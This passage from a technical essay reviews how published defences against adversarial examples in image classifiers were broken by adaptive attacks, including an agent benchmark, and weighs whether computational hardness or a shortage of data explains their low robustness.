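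They broke six of the seven defences completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. They could not get accuracy below the claimed level for the remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training.

They also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
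- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation ball doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under its designers' own attack, which used full access to the network, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. Full access to the network can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the designers' attack must have been missing adversarial examples.

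Researchers later began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because the signs don't cover every case. They focus mainly on defences that add random noise inside the network.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

An *adaptive attack* is one designed for a particular defence. In 2017 almost no designers tested their defences this way, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the better tests had led to better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, with no more than one for each basic idea, and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed. The designers of all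 but one accepted that the attacks worked.

None of the attacks needed new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had run the attack for too few steps. For example, one ensemble's designers ran PGD for only ten steps (an ensemble is a group of networks that vote).

Another ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the ensemble picks the label that best fits the pattern of answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which is about 8/255, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then get more than about 10% right on ten equally common labels. The reported accuracies were too high because the code contained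 a chain of logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled out but made the gradients numerically unstable. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and used a more stable objective and several restarts, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 5%.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately disrupts gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points near the image. Their attack cut accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

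The designers of two other defences had never attacked them as a whole. One defence "purifies" an image by keeping only its strongest frequencies. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker changes up to 55 pixels, though changing 25 can be enough to alter the digit a person sees. A standard attack on the purifier and classifier together needed to change about 15 pixels, the same as with no defence.

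The other was the detector by Roth and colleagues, which adds noise to an image and checks whether the scores shift in an unusual way. It can detect ordinary attacks because they make the network either too confident or too uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image's scores match those of a real image from another class. The claimed detection rate of 71.4% fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flags unaltered images.

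### Sabre and automated re-testing

Defences have continued to be published and then broken despite better guidelines. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. That same year, Nicholas Carlini found a bug in their evaluation code and showed that correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero. Diallo and Patras then added a new component, but another one-line correction broke that version too.

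Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench, which some of the same researchers built, tests whether AI agents can. Starting from over 600,000 papers, the team found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, but could get the code for only 46 papers to run. These papers gave 51 implementations, and the team added 24 simplified ones from a course on testing defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it breaks the defence if it pushes robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

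| Agent | Real research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

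A defence that an agent failed to break isn't necessarily robust, because the agents mostly had trouble getting the code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, and broke 11. None of the models in the first version of the benchmark broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The agents did far better on the exercises, which cover defences from the same literature in cleaner code. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published defence is broken, since they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings.

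The 2026 review *Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's settings. Another 2026 review, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describes adaptive attacks breaking each new set of defences in turn, and finds no defence that scales, comes with proofs and is robust in practice.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of defence and by what went wrong. Unlabelled percentages are robust accuracies. Datasets and perturbation sizes differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

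| Defence | Kind | Claimed | Re-tested | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | training method | 0.5% of attacks succeed | 100% succeed | gradients rounded to zero |
| Network that reads inner layers | detector | 99% of attacks caught | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | weak attacks in the original test |
| Noise test by Roth and colleagues | detector | 71.4% of attacks caught | 0% caught | attacks not aimed at the detector |
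| Image quilting and similar methods | purifier | over 60% | 0% | uninformative gradients |
| PixelDefend | purifier | 46% | 9% | uninformative gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | randomised layer | 32.8% | 0.0% | attacks fitted to a few fixed patterns |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | non-differentiable layer | 80% | 30% | uninformative gradients |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | non-differentiable layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | uninformative gradients |
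| Error-correcting codes | ensemble | 57% | under 5% | unstable code |
| Cascade adversarial training | training method | 16% | 15% | low robustness, correctly reported |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | training method | 47% | 44% | low robustness, almost correctly reported |

The causes overlap. A bug can make gradients uninformative, as in the error-correcting codes defence, and a designer who tries only gradient attacks won't notice. These causes explain only why designers overestimated their defences. In most rows, the underlying problem is that the network had little or no robustness to begin with. The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 fit the same pattern, since none improved significantly on a good fixed network.

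Any kind of defence can fail this way. Adding a component to adversarial training can even make it worse, because if the attack used in training can't find the network's adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both had lower accuracy under attack than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone.

The ICLR 2018 study is the best guide to how common false claims were, because it covers nearly every defence of its type at that conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied are a less representative sample, although they chose them before knowing the results.

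### False claims and low robustness

A defence can fail by being less robust than its designers claimed, or by offering little robustness even when they reported it accurately. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than claimed. The designers of cascade adversarial training had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, and the re-test gave 15%. Their claim was accurate, but a network that misclassifies about five in six images under attack is of little use.

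Standard adversarial training is the most important defence whose robustness claim was accurate. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues. RobustBench lists the network at 44.04% under the stronger AutoAttack. Tramèr calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that has stood the test of time. More than half of the images are still vulnerable, and training against L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against other kinds.

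AutoAdvExBench doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, because it compares a defence's robust accuracy with its clean accuracy and not with what its designers claimed. The network by Madry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so it would count as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half of that, 43.57%. Its robust accuracy is 44.04%. If a stronger attack found adversarial examples for another 1% of the images, the network would count as broken, just like defences whose accuracy fell to zero.

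Sound certificates rule out false claims of robustness. Attacks give an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, which better attacks can only lower, and certificates give a lower limit, which better verifiers can only raise. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, the true value lies between the certified 35.84% and the 36.69% measured with AutoAttack, and no future attack within the same ball can bring the measured accuracy below 35.84%, unless the verifier has a bug or rounding errors invalidate its proofs. By either measure, though, the network fails on more than 60% of the images.

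## How well the asymmetry explains the failures

The gap in computational complexity between attacking and training explains only a small part of why designers so often believed that weak defences were strong, and of why robustness stays low even where they measure it correctly. Weak tests account for most of the false claims of robustness, and the low robustness of well-tested image classifiers seems to result more from a shortage of data than from a shortage of computation.

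### The case for the asymmetry

Marro and Lombardi base their explanation on two properties that they expect real networks to share with those in their proofs: networks can learn functions as complicated as Boolean formulas, and robustness must hold for every input in the ball. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, even a perfect verifier wouldn't make the defender's search easy in the worst case.

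In the thesis that preceded the paper, Marro lists six advantages of the attacker:

- The attacker can study the finished defence, but its designer has to guess what future attacks will look like.
- The defender needs data about genuine inputs, and the attacker doesn't.
- The defender has to keep the classifier accurate.
- The attacker works on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect all of them.
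- One adversarial example is enough for the attacker, but the defender can't leave any.
- The defender needs one particular label, while any wrong label will usually do for the attacker.

The theorem covers only one of the attacker's advantages, which is that the defender must exclude every adversarial example. It holds even for a single input and assumes nothing about accuracy or data. The attacker's other advantages are informal but real. For example, MagNet, a defence that relies on a model of genuine images, failed when Carlini and Wagner searched for altered images that the model also accepted as genuine.

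The explanation is right that robust training takes more computation than ordinary training and that proofs of robustness are harder to obtain than attacks. But ten-step adversarial training takes only about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, which is far from an exponential gap. If the asymmetry were the main cause of the failures, we would also expect hard instances to be common in practice, defences that avoid the training problem to last longer, and networks to be hard to make robust even on their own training images.

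### Attackers rarely meet hard instances

The theorems show that attacking is hard too. On a network that encodes a 3SAT formula, PGD does no better than guessing assignments. If trained networks resembled that one, attackers would be the first to struggle. In practice, a few hundred gradient steps are usually enough, and the attacks that Marro and Lombardi ran on small networks were nearly exact. When a defence did stop gradient attacks, attackers repaired the gradient and continued, without having to search through exponentially many cases.

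Easy attacks also weaken the argument about training. If an attack is fast and nearly exact, a defender can use it in place of a verifier to check a candidate network quickly. The defender then has to find parameters that pass a quick test, which is also what ordinary training requires. Ordinary training is NP-complete when parameters have limited length, yet gradient descent routinely handles it well enough. We therefore can't predict which kind of training will fail from its worst-case complexity class alone.

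Robust training might push networks towards the hard cases. Some evidence supports this, since the attacks had larger errors on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones. For large adversarially trained networks, nobody knows how large the errors are, because verifiers can't compute the exact answer.

### Defences that avoid the training problem

The theorem applies to defenders who fix the parameters before the input arrives, and Marro and Lombardi stress that a defence can sidestep it by working at inference time. Yet many of the broken defences they cite as evidence work at inference time, including detectors, purifiers and the nine test-time defences Croce and colleagues re-tested. Defensive distillation does choose parameters during training, but it doesn't search for parameters that make a whole ball robust, which is the problem the theorem shows to be hard.

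Marro's thesis provides data for a rough test. It scores 45 defences against four guidelines meant to cancel the attacker's advantages, and records which defences other researchers had broken by 2022. The table counts the defences with a clear yes or no on each of the two guidelines that concern the asymmetry most directly, and includes partial breaks.

| Guideline | Broken, among defences that follow it | Broken, among defences that don't |
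|---|---|---|
| Use the particular input at inference time | 12 of 14 (86%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Solve a problem no stricter than the attacker's | 12 of 14 (86%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |

Following either guideline made no visible difference. Adversarial training violates all four guidelines, and it is one of only eight defences on the list that nobody had broken. The samples are small, and "unbroken" may just mean that nobody had tried to break the defence. Still, the list of cases presented with the explanation does not support it.

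### Robust training succeeds on the training images

If the robust training problem were the bottleneck in practice, training would fail on the training images themselves.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the opposite. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from PGD. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly, but its accuracy on new images was about 50 points lower, at 47%. (They give its standard test *error* as about 87%, which must mean accuracy.) An MNIST network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test images.

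PGD can miss adversarial examples, so this result alone doesn't prove that the network was robust on its training images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, removed that doubt with certificates. Their networks use the same principle as SortNet, but for Euclidean distance, so certificates are easy to compute. One network had a certified accuracy of 93% on the CIFAR-10 training images and 62% on new ones, at a radius of 36/255. Another, trained without data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and masking), had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times larger.

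Marro and Lombardi's definition of a ReLU network covers these networks, because ReLUs can compute the networks' activation function, which sorts pairs of numbers. Gradient descent found provably robust parameters for tens of thousands of inputs at once, although doing so for even a single input is hard in the worst case. The networks failed on images outside the training set, which the theorem does not cover.

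This evidence is limited because a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows much smaller changes than an L∞ radius of 8/255. Certified training reduces accuracy far more at the L∞ radius. There, the need for a bound that can be computed quickly restricts what the network learns, so computation may well be part of the obstacle.

### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. In their model, each input has d coordinates and a label y of +1 or −1. An input with label y is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a hidden vector with coordinates of typical size 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4).

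One example (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate classifier, which labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with w = yx. The noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but the signal adds up over all d coordinates.

Now suppose an adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is small. The adversary subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Inputs with either label then look the same to the learner, so it can only guess. The adversary can do this as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in size. Robust learning therefore needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, and about ε²√d are enough for small constant ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55.

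The bound holds for learners with unlimited computing power, so a practical algorithm for every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would not remove it.

The amount of extra data depends on the kind of input. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough for a robust classifier. This may explain why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is much easier than CIFAR-10. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer, networks needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

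Prach and Lampert found a task with a much larger gap. All but one of the coordinates are randomly −1 or +1, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an adversary can defeat it by setting that coordinate to 0. A classifier that computes φ from the other coordinates is both accurate and robust, but learning φ requires examples of almost every combination.

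With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to make robust learning fail. The first 22 can take about 4.2 million combinations of values, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, no learner can do better than guessing, which limits average robust accuracy to about 50.6%. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

Real images are less extreme than this, but experiments on them support the same conclusion. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation constant by making more passes over the smaller sets. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and the gains levelled off. The best network of this type that they cite was trained with a million generated images and had a certified accuracy of 78.1%.

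A shortage of training data can explain why adversarial training and certified training both achieve low robustness, and why detectors do little better. Tramèr's conversion turns a detector into a classifier that is robust at half the radius, and it needs no extra training examples. Any lower bound on the data needed for robust classification therefore also applies to detectors at twice the radius. The data explanation is compatible with the asymmetry, since a problem can be both short of data and computationally hard, but it doesn't explain why designers overestimated their defences.

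### Tasks that are computationally hard to learn robustly

Marro and Lombardi make no assumptions about how inputs are distributed. Other researchers have asked whether robust learning can be computationally hard when the examples are random, which is closer to practice.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet. Against the data explanation, the paper proves that if a robust classifier is among N candidates, a learner with unlimited time can find one using on the order of log N examples. This is consistent with Prach and Lampert's example, in which d coordinates allow 2^(2^(d−1)) different rules, because the logarithm of that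 number is still exponential in d.

Bubeck and colleagues supported the computational explanation by constructing a task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no adversary. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine one, but finding it takes exponentially many *statistical queries* (requests for approximate averages over the data). Most common learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, need only such averages. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) dropped the restriction to statistical queries and relied on a standard cryptographic assumption instead.

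Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, need only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their task works as follows:

1. A secret key k determines a function F_k with a one-bit output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_k from a random function.
2. An input of class 0 contains a random string x followed by F_k(x). An input of class 1 contains x followed by the opposite bit. An error-correcting code protects the whole string.
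3. The class itself appears at the front as one extra, unprotected bit.

An ordinary learner can read the first bit and always be right. A classifier that contains the key can ignore that bit, correct the errors and check F_k(x), even if an adversary changes an eighth of the bits. But once the adversary erases the first bit, a learner without the key has to predict F_k, which no efficient learner can do better than chance.

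Another of their tasks relies on *learning parity with noise* (LPN). The learner must find a secret vector s, given a random matrix A of zeros and ones and the vector As + e, computed modulo 2, where e is random noise that flips each bit with a small probability. Nobody has proved that LPN is NP-hard, although Marro and Lombardi describe it that way. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that NP-hardness is known for worst-case versions, in which an adversary may choose the matrix and the noise. Whether the hardness of the random version follows from worst-case assumptions is a central open question.

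The partial results don't close this gap. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) describes an earlier reduction from worst-case decoding with very few errors to random instances in which almost half of the bits are wrong. The robust learning task of Degwekar and colleagues needs hardness at a much lower noise rate, of order 1/√n for an n-bit secret. Aggarwal and colleagues reach that rate, but only by assuming that two decoding problems, one for a code and one for its dual, are simultaneously hard. Robust learning of this task is therefore as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but P ≠ NP alone isn't known to imply that hardness.

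Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn in their sense, one can build a one-way function from the task. They would find it very surprising if photographs could be used to build cryptography, so they suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably an efficient way to learn one. Their definition of "hard" is strict, since it requires a single efficient attack that reduces every efficient learner to chance. Image classification could still be hard in a weaker sense.

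The CIFAR-10 experiments support the same conclusion. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above chance and rises with each doubling of the data, whereas an efficient learner in the task with the secret key stays at chance however many examples it has time to read.

For some simple tasks, the amount of data is again the obstacle. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 are all 1". Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of 1,000 bits and the true rule requires 30 particular bits to be 1. The rule holds for about one input in a billion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labelled "false", and the learner cannot tell from them which bits matter. An adversary who may flip 30 bits can always make the rule true, and the learner cannot recognise the change.

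(An error here means disagreeing with the true rule at the altered input, not changing the label within a ball.)

Gourdeau and colleagues found that the ordinary learning algorithm is already robust when the adversary can change up to on the order of log n of the n bits, but that no algorithm can learn robustly from polynomially many examples when the adversary can change more. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of bits the adversary can change, while ordinary learning of these rules needs a number proportional to n. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) proves that a larger class of rules is efficiently learnable when the adversary can change only a logarithmic number of bits.

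### Fragile features and the loss of accuracy

In several of these tasks, a fragile signal reveals the label, while the signal that survives an attack is hard to learn. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that real data contain such *non-robust features*, patterns that help a classifier label new images but that a small perturbation can overwrite.

Prach and Lampert looked for them in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. They kept only some of the 3,072 components and trained an ordinary network and a certifiable one on what remained. The table gives accuracy on new images.

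| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy with them alone. They are useless to the certifiable network, because a small perturbation can hide anything they contain. But ordinary networks don't depend on them completely, since removing them lowers accuracy only from 94% to 91%.

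Fragile features help explain why undefended networks have almost no robust accuracy, and why adding a purifier or a detector seldom helps much. They also suggest why robustness takes more data, since a robust network can't rely on some of the signals that make ordinary classification easy. These explanations are consistent with the asymmetry but don't depend on it.

If the signals that an adversary can't flip are sometimes wrong, robustness reduces accuracy. Suppose one coordinate is −1 or +1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while a second is −0.01 or +0.01 and always matches. An adversary can change each coordinate by 0.02. A classifier that is always right on unaltered inputs must give different labels to (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), but the adversary can turn either input into the other. The same holds when the first coordinate is −1, so this classifier's accuracy under attack is zero.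 A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tramèr cites a 2019 theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that establishes such a trade-off for certain natural tasks, and he shows that it extends to detectors.

The trade-off also appears in networks. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss function. The first setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and the second gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

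This explains why defenders have to give up some accuracy, but probably not why robust accuracy is so low. People recognise most images accurately despite small perturbations, so much better classifiers must be possible. Standard and robust accuracy have also risen together on RobustBench since 2018, as networks grew and trained on more data.

### What weak tests explain

Poor evaluation explains the false claims better than any theory about training does, but it does not explain why a correctly tested defence has low robustness.

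Complexity theory helps explain these failures, but the relevant gap is between the difficulty of attacking a fixed network and that of certifying it, which arises before anyone tries to train a robust one. If certification were easy, designers could have checked their claims and reviewers could have demanded proofs. But this gap excuses few of the failures, because existing attacks, with small changes, broke most of the defences. Their designers could have found the problem without a verifier.

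### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when one changes the training method, the data or the test.

| Explanation | Experiment | Predicted result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "for all" condition is too hard to handle | find worst-case inputs more accurately during training | robust accuracy rises on training images and on new ones | ten-step PGD beats cheaper attacks, but networks already fit their training images |
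| Too little data | add images and keep computation fixed | robust accuracy rises on new images | about 5 points per doubling |
| Cryptographic hardness of learning | add both data and computation | efficient learners stay near chance | doesn't fit CIFAR-10 |
| Accuracy trade-off | add data and track both accuracies | one can rise only if the other falls | both have risen |
| Weak tests | have outsiders attack each defence before publication | claims become accurate, but robustness stays low | fits adversarial training |

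The best way to compare the effects of the asymmetry and the shortage of data would be to vary both in one experiment. A researcher could train small networks on datasets of several sizes, once with PGD and once with a complete verifier that finds the worst input in each ball, keeping the architecture and the number of updates fixed. The verifier would also measure the final robustness, because a weak attack could overestimate it.

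If training on exact worst-case inputs raised robust accuracy on new images more than doubling the data several times did, that would be good evidence for Marro and Lombardi's explanation. If it helped only on the training images, the bottleneck would be data. The verifier limits the experiment to networks with perhaps tens of thousands of parameters, so the result might not carry over to large ones. For large networks, one can still compare training with 10, 100 and 1,000 PGD steps, although no number of steps guarantees finding the worst input.
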